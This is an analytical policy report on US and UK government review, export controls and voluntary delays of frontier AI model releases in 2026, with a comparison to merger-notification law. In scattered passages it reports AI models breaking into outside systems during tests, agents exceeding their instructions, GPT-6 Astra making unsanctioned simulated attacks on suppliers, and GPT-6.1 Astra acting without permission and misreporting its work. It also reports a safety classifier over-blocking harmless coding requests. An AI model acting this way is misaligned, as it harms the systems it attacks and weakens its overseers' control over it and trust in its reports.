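Nobody has shown that the limited release prevented an attack. OpenAI said its most capable version, Sol, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it didn't produce a complete, working exploit by itself. These results were a reason to expect limited harm from an immediate public release, though OpenAI accepted that tests can't cover every use.

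Notice may still have made the intervention less disruptive. Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its public release, so no customer lost a product they were already using. They made their request about Fable 5 three days after release, and Anthropic's customers lost access overnight. Officials had early notice of both models but raised their concerns before launch only with OpenAI. By then they also had the experience of the Fable dispute, which had begun two weeks earlier.

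### Later models under the new framework

Releases after August, when the administration finished its testing framework, should be a better guide to how the formal process works. But they are harder to judge because nobody has to confirm that a review took place.

OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review, and Altman called the process "productive". His comment doesn't show whether the review changed the release, because he might have said the same if officials had found a serious weakness and OpenAI had fixed it, or if they had simply finished on time.

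Google first opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, and access was still limited on 28 October, when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its index. A government request might explain the limit, but so might a shortage of computing power or Google's own safety concerns. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April, before the executive order existed, so a limited launch isn't by itself a sign of government review.

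Anthropic's next release suggests that its dealings with the government had become easier. The company released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Fable 5.1 Now On Claude for Government*, and was offering it to federal agencies that month. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reports that Teresa Carlson, who leads Anthropic's government business, said the company had worked very closely with the White House to release models "as quickly as possible". Carlson was speaking to potential government customers and had an interest in describing the relationship as good.

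### Delays the companies chose

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying within limits and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but more likely to act without permission.

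Jain cited test results and mentioned no government request. But public pressure may have affected the standard OpenAI set. Between 21 July and 18 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that one of their models had broken into outside systems during testing, according to a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions.

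The announcement also came a day before Altman's keynote at OpenAI's developer conference and a meeting between Trump and the heads of the main AI companies. OpenAI could have expected to benefit from looking careful that week. This doesn't make the safety problem less real, but it makes it hard to know whether OpenAI would have released the same model in March, before the incidents.

#### Anthropic's announcements of 30 November

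Amodei announced several delays in an essay on 30 November, and some reports treated them as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay in a model's public release. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* agrees with WPXI and describes the release pause as a separate step.

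The pause on releases concerns models that Anthropic had already built. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying the company had postponed some launches because its classifiers for detecting misuse weren't good enough for more capable models. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. In both cases it acted on a problem it had found in its own safeguards.

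The pre-training delay was more of a policy choice. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had caused it. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is moving well over 100 people from model development to security, alignment and monitoring. Smaller research projects will continue during the six-week delay. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with the progress by January.

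Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and WPXI reports that its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the essay came out. Other news might have moved the price, but if investors reward caution, the company had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to announce the delay. Johnson quotes Amodei as also wanting to show that responsible practices are possible and to use "market-like forces" to spread them to competitors.

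The essay itself gave unusually early public notice. Defenders, governments and Anthropic's competitors learned in November that Anthropic would not begin pre-training its next model until January. Amodei said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about a tenth to a quarter of a lead of that length. A competitor could use that time to catch up, or it could slow down too because the leader had.

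### Sorting the delays by cause

The table separates Anthropic's two kinds of delay, so the six cases take up seven rows.

| Model | Contact with the US government beforehand | What changed | How long | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Preview and testing, from a week or several weeks before launch | Both off the market from 12 June; Mythos 5 partly back on 26 June, Fable 5 on 1 July; new classifier | 19 days for Fable 5 | Amazon's report and a government order, both after release |
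| GPT-5.6 | Previews for about a month | About 20 approved companies from 26 June; public launch set for 9 July | 13 days | Government request, perhaps with OpenAI's own testing |
| GPT-6 Astra | Government review | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None mentioned by OpenAI | No release, announced on 28 September | Open-ended | OpenAI's own tests, after public incidents |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Unclear | Selected users only in October | Unclear | Unclear |
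| Anthropic's finished models | None given as the reason | General release paused, announced on 30 November | Until classifiers improve | Anthropic's own tests |
| Anthropic's next model | None given as the reason | Pre-training moved from November to January | At least six weeks | Company policy |

The longest delay with a stated length is the six-week pause in training that Anthropic chose, at 42 days compared with 32 for the two government interventions combined. The comparison is rough, because a pause in training delays a future product, whereas the order against Fable 5 took away one that people were using. It does suggest that things other than government action can slow developers down, and that notice didn't cause most of the delays in 2026.

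Six cases can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. The GPT-5.6 case shows that a developer may accept limits after giving notice, even when the official position is that it doesn't have to. The Fable 5 case shows that early access doesn't guarantee an early decision. Neither case shows what would happen with a developer that had less to fear from the government.

The cases also can't show that reviews are useless. If government review prevented a serious harm in one release out of ten, there would still be a 53 per cent chance that it prevented none in six releases. Only three of the six models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra) clearly had some form of government preview or review, and for three releases the chance is 73 per cent. Even a valuable review system would therefore probably prevent no serious harm in its first few months.

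The six releases also influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than six independent ones would. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic, by which time officials knew more about handling a launch. The companies' autumn decisions followed a summer of security incidents.

### What the interventions cost

#### Customers and defenders

All Fable 5 users lost access on 12 June, including the Americans whom the order didn't cover. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them had nothing to do with the suspected weakness. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about citizenship and nationality.

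Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access. HSF Kramer warns other international companies that they could also lose access to American models suddenly and advises them to make contingency plans. The effect could last longer than the 19 days, because a business that has lost a tool once may hesitate to rely on it again.

The order also took Mythos 5 away for two weeks from the defenders who were using it to find flaws. If the order was meant to protect software from attackers, this worked against its aim. When the government relented on 26 June, more than 100 American companies and institutions were to get the model back, according to a Reuters report cited in LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026). On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including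 those abroad.

Some of the harm has continued since Fable's return because Anthropic's new classifier wrongly blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company said it would work to reduce these false alarms.

#### Approval one customer at a time

Approving customers one by one is manageable with 20 companies but would be very slow with thousands. Critics of informal licensing complain that developers have no published criteria and no appeals, and under customer-by-customer approval the same complaint applies to the developers' customers.

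The limit on GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks, and customers waiting for it still had older models, so they lost less than Anthropic's customers did. OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step towards a wider release and a repeatable process for later models.

#### Uneven treatment

The government asked OpenAI for a limited launch but ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access, partly because Anthropic had refused a voluntary withdrawal while OpenAI accepted the request. Timing also explains some of the difference, because withdrawing a public model is a much bigger concession than postponing a launch. Politics might explain the rest, but two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations. Axios saw the limits on GPT-5.6 as a sign that the government was no longer singling Anthropic out.

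Notice to the US government also doesn't guarantee notice to its allies. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision caused concern in the British government because the institute had previously worked with the company.

#### How officials explain it

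Officials have defended the interventions as a way to keep advanced hacking tools from foreign militaries and intelligence services, DW reported. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. A week later, when Axios reported that OpenAI had a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official denied granting any permission and said decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

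Both statements could be true, because Lutnick was describing a model under a legal order and the White House official was describing a model that had never been under one. A developer planning a launch still has to guess which description will apply to its model.

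## Does notice need the power to stop a release?

Notice has the most effect when the recipient can do something the developer wants to avoid. A credible threat to sue, cut off government contracts or restrict foreign access can be enough, even if the recipient has no formal power to approve releases. Even without a threat, developers sometimes fix the problems that testers report. American officials can already make several of these threats, although the one they used in June 2026 has a weak legal basis.

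### The power behind a voluntary order

Executive Order 14409 lets developers decline government review, but it doesn't limit what the government can do to those that decline. In July 2026 a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. According to S&P Global (2026), he replied that his office had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer skipped the voluntary process, and that developers now knew this.

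An "is-informed" letter, the tool BIS used against Anthropic, privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, and it takes effect at once. According to Just Security, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Kessler said the letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce can therefore act alone within a day, and it doesn't have to treat similar companies alike. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a report that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

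Officials can also put pressure on developers through government purchasing. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how the military used its models. Officials have since proposed contract terms that would let agencies use any AI they buy almost without restriction, HSF Kramer reports. Neither step concerned a release, but both show developers with government customers how much business they could lose in a dispute. OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law would go further and ban frontier models from government systems until they had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the government could do this without any new legal authority. Such a ban would have little influence on a developer that doesn't sell to the government.

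The third source of pressure is the prospect of stricter rules. Kessler expects the government to write more of them for frontier releases. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a voluntary scheme many companies join tends to become the standard by which others judge every company, so a developer that stays out could look careless.

### Is using a model an export?

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by Mayer Brown lawyers on Mondaq, examines the two legal grounds cited in the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter covered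 foreign nationals of every country, and the lawyers know of no precedent for using the second ground so broadly.

It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- **The model's weights** are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees and not its ordinary customers.
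- **The model's answers** might count if they contained information needed to develop something already under export control, such as certain hacking tools. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter didn't mention particular answers or say which controlled items they would help someone make.
- **Access to the running model** is what the letter restricted, and it is the hardest to fit into the law.

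Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. But a customer who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

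Commerce's best argument is probably that access to a model gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay counters that BIS already exempts compiled programs from the deemed export rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, but it concerns chips and servers, according to its announcement. The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to data centres that provide a certain amount of computing power to Chinese companies. As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, it also formally removed the weights of the most advanced models from the list of controlled technologies, ending a Biden-era control that the Trump administration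 had never enforced. BIS still hasn't published a rule that makes using a model an export.

Legion, a legal technology company, brought the one customer lawsuit over the June letter that might have settled the question, but dropped it once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing and had Fable back in 19 days. A developer starts losing revenue on the day the letter arrives, while a court case can take months, so a weak legal basis may not reduce the government's leverage much.

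The leverage depends on the developer being able to switch the model off. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. For Fable, the chokepoint was Anthropic's servers. An open-weight model that people have already downloaded has no chokepoint.

### What happened when companies no longer had to give notice

The best evidence about notice backed by enforcement power comes from American merger law. Before 1976, companies could merge and combine their operations before the government found out, which made the merger very hard to undo. *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) describes one case that took the government 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 made companies planning large mergers notify the two federal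 competition agencies and then wait, usually for 10 to 30 days. The agencies use that time to decide whether to go to court, but they don't approve mergers themselves.

In February 2001 Congress raised the size at which companies had to report a merger from roughly \$10–15 million to \$50 million. The rules on which mergers were legal stayed the same, so the agencies could still sue over a \$30 million merger between competitors, but the companies no longer had to tell them about it.

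Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change to measure what notice had been doing. He compared mergers that became exempt in 2001 with larger ones that companies always had to report. Within each group, he compared mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to reduce competition, with all other mergers. If $\Delta H$ is the change after 2001 in the yearly number of mergers between competitors and $\Delta N$ is the change in other mergers, the estimate is roughly

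$$(\Delta H_{\text{exempt}} - \Delta N_{\text{exempt}}) - (\Delta H_{\text{large}} - \Delta N_{\text{large}})$$

A general fall in small mergers would affect both terms in the first bracket and cancel out. A new enthusiasm for buying competitors of any size would affect both brackets and also cancel out. Only companies making small mergers with competitors had much to gain from the agencies not hearing about the deals.

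The yearly averages below come from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018), except for the last row, which divides investigations by mergers.

| Average per year | Newly exempt, 1994–2000 | Newly exempt, 2002–2011 | Always reportable, 1994–2000 | Always reportable, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |
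| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |
| Investigations per 100 mergers | 7.5 | 0.8 | 18.6 | 19.7 |

Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell by more than 90 per cent, while the agencies investigated larger mergers at about the same rate as before. Wollmann estimated part of the count for exempt mergers by doubling the Justice Department's figures, because he couldn't observe those of the other agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An error in that estimate couldn't explain a fall this large.

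Mergers were less common overall after 2001, but Wollmann estimates about 324 more mergers between competitors each year than expected from the comparison groups. The estimate falls to 241 when the software industry is excluded and to 235 when mergers above \$150 million are excluded. Both are more than four standard errors from zero.

The agencies had blocked only about 13 mergers a year before 2001, so they would not have blocked most of the extra mergers. Wollmann concludes that companies had been avoiding mergers they expected the agencies to challenge. The agencies can therefore have a large effect even if they rarely intervene. Barrios and Wollmann (2023), in *A New Era of Midnight Mergers*, note that only about 3 per cent of notified mergers received an in-depth request for information between 2000 and 2020, and that if deterrence were perfect there would be no enforcement to observe.

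Stapp accepts that the change led to more mergers but doubts that Wollmann showed any harm. Wollmann's industry categories are often much broader than the markets in which companies compete, so two companies in the same category may not be competitors. Blocked mergers fell from 13 to 9 a year, but those numbers are also too small to show whether enforcement weakened. Wollmann acknowledged that the study couldn't weigh the costs of the change against its benefits.

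His later study of kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers part of this objection. Between 1996 and 2017 about 4,000 American dialysis centres changed owners, and companies had to report about half of those changes. Where a reportable purchase would have left one company dominating a local market, the FTC made the buyer give up the centre in nearly 90 per cent of cases. It almost never did so for exempt purchases, even those that created a local monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rates fell 2 percentage points, from 86 per cent. Wollmann estimates that making companies report every purchase would have produced about \$2.1 billion in benefits and added \$10 million in agency costs.

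#### What this implies for AI

The agencies had the same power over small mergers before and after 2001, but they hardly used it once companies stopped notifying them. This is good evidence that such power is of little use without notice. Because the agencies could always sue, this history doesn't directly show whether notice works without that power. The change also ended the waiting period, so Wollmann's estimate combines the effects of notice and delay.

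Barrios and Wollmann come closer to testing notice alone. They study exempt mergers, which buyers had to disclose to their investors if the price was at least 10 per cent of the buyer's assets. The number of mergers between competitors changed abruptly at that line, but the number of other mergers didn't. This suggests that publicity deters some companies from buying competitors even without a waiting period, but probably because an agency might read the announcement and sue.

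Companies also disclosed less about their mergers once they could. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann finds that after 2001 the number of mergers with an undisclosed price grew by nearly 50 per cent relative to other mergers. In a voluntary AI scheme, the developers with the most to hide might also be the least willing to submit their models.

The comparison with mergers is less useful for AI releases. A small merger can escape attention for years, but the government will hear about a frontier model by the day it is released. Dangerous tests and internal uses are more like small mergers, because officials may never learn of them. Courts have also applied a legal standard to mergers for decades, and nobody has agreed on one for dangerous models. The merger agencies receive more than a thousand notices a year, enough for companies to learn which mergers the agencies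 will challenge, but only a few frontier models come out each year.

### Three ways to design a review

Under **notice only**, which is how Executive Order 14409 works on paper, the developer releases the model when it chooses, whatever officials advise.

Under OpenAI's June 2026 plan, developers would have to submit their most capable models to CAISI for evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

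Under **approval before release**, a model must pass a test before it can be released, as in Amodei's aviation-style plan and the compulsory stage that Hassabis wants to reach later. Hassabis's test would apply to open and closed models from any country, but not to start-ups or academic systems. TechCentral reports that AI companies would fund the testing body, as Wall Street firms fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, and that most of its board would be independent.

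| | Notice only | Mandatory test with a deadline | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The tester is late** | The developer releases on schedule | The developer may release without penalty | The model waits, unless the law sets a limit |
| **The tester misses a danger** | The release goes ahead, as it would have anyway | The release goes ahead with a reassuring public report | The release goes ahead with official approval |
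| **The tester raises a false alarm** | The developer can ignore it, at some risk of retaliation | The developer can publish a reply and release | Officials keep a safe and useful model off the market |
| **Politicians direct the tester** | They can apply private pressure, with no decision to appeal | They can't use the test to block the model, but can publish a damaging report | They can block a company they dislike, unless a court or an independent board stops them |

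These designs differ most when the tester is late. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises OpenAI's plan because the requirement would weaken just when CAISI was busiest, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. It also notes that OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws covering the same risks. If Congress did that before CAISI was ready, developers could face neither state rules nor a working federal test.

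Whether a late test is worth waiting for depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose finishing the test takes $d$ more days, each day of delay costs $c$, and there is a probability $p$ that the test would prevent harm worth $H$. Waiting is worthwhile if

$$pH > cd$$

If a test delays a release by 15 days and each day costs \$20 million (both invented figures), the delay costs \$300 million. If the test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the harm, waiting is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed \$300 billion. That would rule out waiting over most software flaws but might justify it for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. A single default for all risks will therefore be wrong for some models.

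An approval requirement gives politicians the most direct power, but a law could require them to publish their reasons and let the developer appeal. Officials who rely on informal pressure don't have to explain themselves to a court. Neither OpenAI's plan nor Hassabis's would by itself remove the government's export control powers, so an administration that disliked a test result could still send another letter. The companies could bias the process too, since they would fund Hassabis's body and, under OpenAI's plan, help CAISI develop its methods.

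Merger law offers a compromise. A developer would notify the government, wait for a fixed period, and then be free to release the model unless officials persuaded a court to stop it. Late testing couldn't delay a release indefinitely, and officials would have to show a judge their evidence. This would work only if Congress defined unacceptable risk clearly enough for a judge to apply the definition within days or weeks.

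### Can reputation and liability replace the power to block?

The strongest argument that notice can work without approval power is that developers have other reasons to listen to testers. If a developer has to publish what testers found, customers and investors can see whether it ignored a warning. Hassabis also expects companies to want the prestige of having a model important enough to test.

The record from 2025 supports this up to a point. OpenAI and Anthropic repaired or rebuilt safeguards after CAISI and UK AISI reported weaknesses, although neither institute could have stopped a release. But the companies agreed that those weaknesses needed fixing. In June 2026, according to David Sacks, as relayed by Rozenshtein, officials asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable or withdraw the model, and the company refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls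 on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's response for the export controls. Persuasion seems to work when both sides agree on the danger. In the Fable case they didn't, and Anthropic's later tests suggest that it had reason to think the weakness was minor.

Liability could give developers a reason to heed warnings. If testers told a developer about a serious flaw and it released the model anyway, a victim's lawyer could use the warning to show that the company knew. Ropes & Gray's point about voluntary schemes also applies, because a court might treat skipping a review that every competitor accepted as a sign of negligence. But information that a company shares with the government could also come out in a lawsuit, a risk Ropes & Gray raises about the clearinghouse on software flaws. That risk could make developers less candid in their notices.

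Criminal law poses a narrower threat. Executive Order 14409 tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Ropes & Gray advises companies to check whether their agents could exceed their authorised access, though it notes that the Supreme Court has read the main computer crime statute narrowly. The risk of prosecution gives a company a reason to control its agents, but not necessarily to warn anyone before a release.

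There is little evidence on how much any of these threats changes a developer's decisions. The merger studies suggest that publicity works partly because someone can sue, which supports using liability as well as government power. OpenAI's plan opposes blanket protection from liability, but the Institute for Security and Technology finds that the plan leaves out details a court would need, such as the standard of care, who could sue and whether following the rules would protect a company. Even a well-written liability law would apply only after the harm. It could compensate the customers of a hacked bank, but it couldn't reverse a pandemic, and a developer might not have enough money to cover the damage.

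## Are the promises kept, and can outsiders tell?

Customers and courts can hold a developer responsible for skipping notice only if they find out. Outsiders can fairly easily check a promise to publish something, but they can rarely check a promise to tell a government about a model early, because the notice is confidential and, in the United States, so is the test that decides which models the promise covers. Much of what the public knows about missed notice comes from journalists and British politicians.

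### Scores for the promises of 2023 and 2024

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the 2023 commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies using only their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest on the promise to protect model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

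A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights, because companies have good reasons not to publish their safeguards and the researchers could give credit only for public evidence. The method works even less well for advance notice, since a company that briefed officials privately every month would look the same as one that never contacted them. The scores are also out of date, since they describe what companies had disclosed by early 2025.

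The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because anyone can look for the document. By 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed had published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored those 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a level of capability at which it would pause development. The criteria go beyond what the companies promised, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. But the signatories had agreed to define the risks that would make them stop, and a framework that leaves this vague meets the commitment in form but not in substance.

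The other Seoul promise, to share further details with governments "as appropriate", is so loose that a company could hardly break it.

Later assessments reached similar conclusions. The International AI Safety Report (2025), written by more than 100 experts and backed by over 30 countries, found in November 2025 that the number of companies with such frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that nobody knew how well they worked in practice. A month later the Future of Life Institute published grades for eight companies' general safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, while the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were in the D range. None of these assessments measured whether companies gave governments notice.

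### When did Google release Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. It published no safety report that day, although it had promised in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models. It published a short model card, a document that summarises a model's tests and limits, on 16 April, 22 days after the release. A fuller version followed at the end of the month.

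Google said it had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the experimental model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by UK AISI and other outside testers.

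Much of the dispute is about what counts as a "release". Google was 22 days late if a release happens when the public can use a model, but on time if it happens when the developer stops calling the model experimental. The Seoul commitments set no number of days and didn't specify which meaning applied. Google's reply about UK AISI doesn't settle the matter either, because a model can also be tested after its release.

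Still, the critics had public evidence, because anyone could count the days between the model's release and the publication of its model card. Outsiders had no way to check the timing of Google's contact with UK AISI.

### The American framework

The White House did not publish its August testing framework, even though the framework is unclassified, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. An official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean the administration would make it public, according to *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report by tportal. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and only developers and researchers who need the criteria will get them.

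OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the scheme. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company outside the briefings would have to decide whether to join without having read it. A company that does join doesn't have to disclose that it has joined.

In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The remark suggests the NSA was not yet getting every model. Access to all models would also go well beyond the June order, which covers only models with advanced hacking ability.

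Secrecy makes it impossible to work out a compliance rate, meaning the share of covered models whose developers gave notice. If officials announced that 12 models had gone through review, outsiders still wouldn't know whether 12 or 20 had qualified. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations has the same weakness, because nobody has published a list of the models CAISI didn't get.

The September accord doesn't fill this gap. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. On 9 October his new AI task force said developers must report security incidents, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. But the guidance that federal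 agencies published a week later made those reports voluntary and gave the public no way to see them.

### What UK AISI received

No British law entitles UK AISI to see a model before release. The institute relies on voluntary agreements with developers, who have given it access for most of its short history. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was among the very few organisations that had been able to use Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

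Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed it in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model. De Zoete added that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

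On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy had been in force for some time before outsiders learned of it from a leak.

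Two days before the report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, asked both companies to confirm the request but had received no answer by publication. It isn't clear whether UK AISI saw any of the three models early.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, "including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Gemini is a Google model, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so it was also hard to say exactly what access it had regained.

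By early December, UK AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, without the public model's guardrails against hacking, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI must have cooperated, though possibly only after release. There is no comparable public sign that Anthropic has given the institute early access to Mythos 5.1 or a later model.

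| Model | Did UK AISI have it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | Yes | Minister in the House of Lords |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | The institute's director |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | The institute's director |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Unclear | Leaked White House request |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear; testing was under way on 12 October | Minister's speech |
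| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unclear; the institute had tested it by early December | The institute's published results |

NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, while Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives talk. The American government could change its mind again. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

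The episode also mattered to people outside both governments, because UK AISI publishes much of what it finds. On 28 September, for example, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The public might never have learned this if only American agencies had tested the model. The administration had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, although a joint one with UK AISI still came out in July.

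Even so, British legislators have had trouble overseeing UK AISI. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained on 7 September that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for an answer. The institute then offered a date when Parliament was in recess for the party conferences.

### California's first year

Under California's SB 53, developers publish transparency reports, and anyone can compare the reports' dates with the release dates. Outsiders cannot see the incident reports or the summaries of risks from internal use, which go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

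The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services won't publish anonymised summaries until 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. So for the law's first year the public can't tell how many incidents companies reported, or whether any company missed a deadline. Even the summaries may not reveal missed deadlines, because they will leave out the companies' names.

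The state may not learn much from the reports either. A company has to report an incident's date, its type and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. Some of the year's best-known incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, probably fell outside the law's narrow definition.

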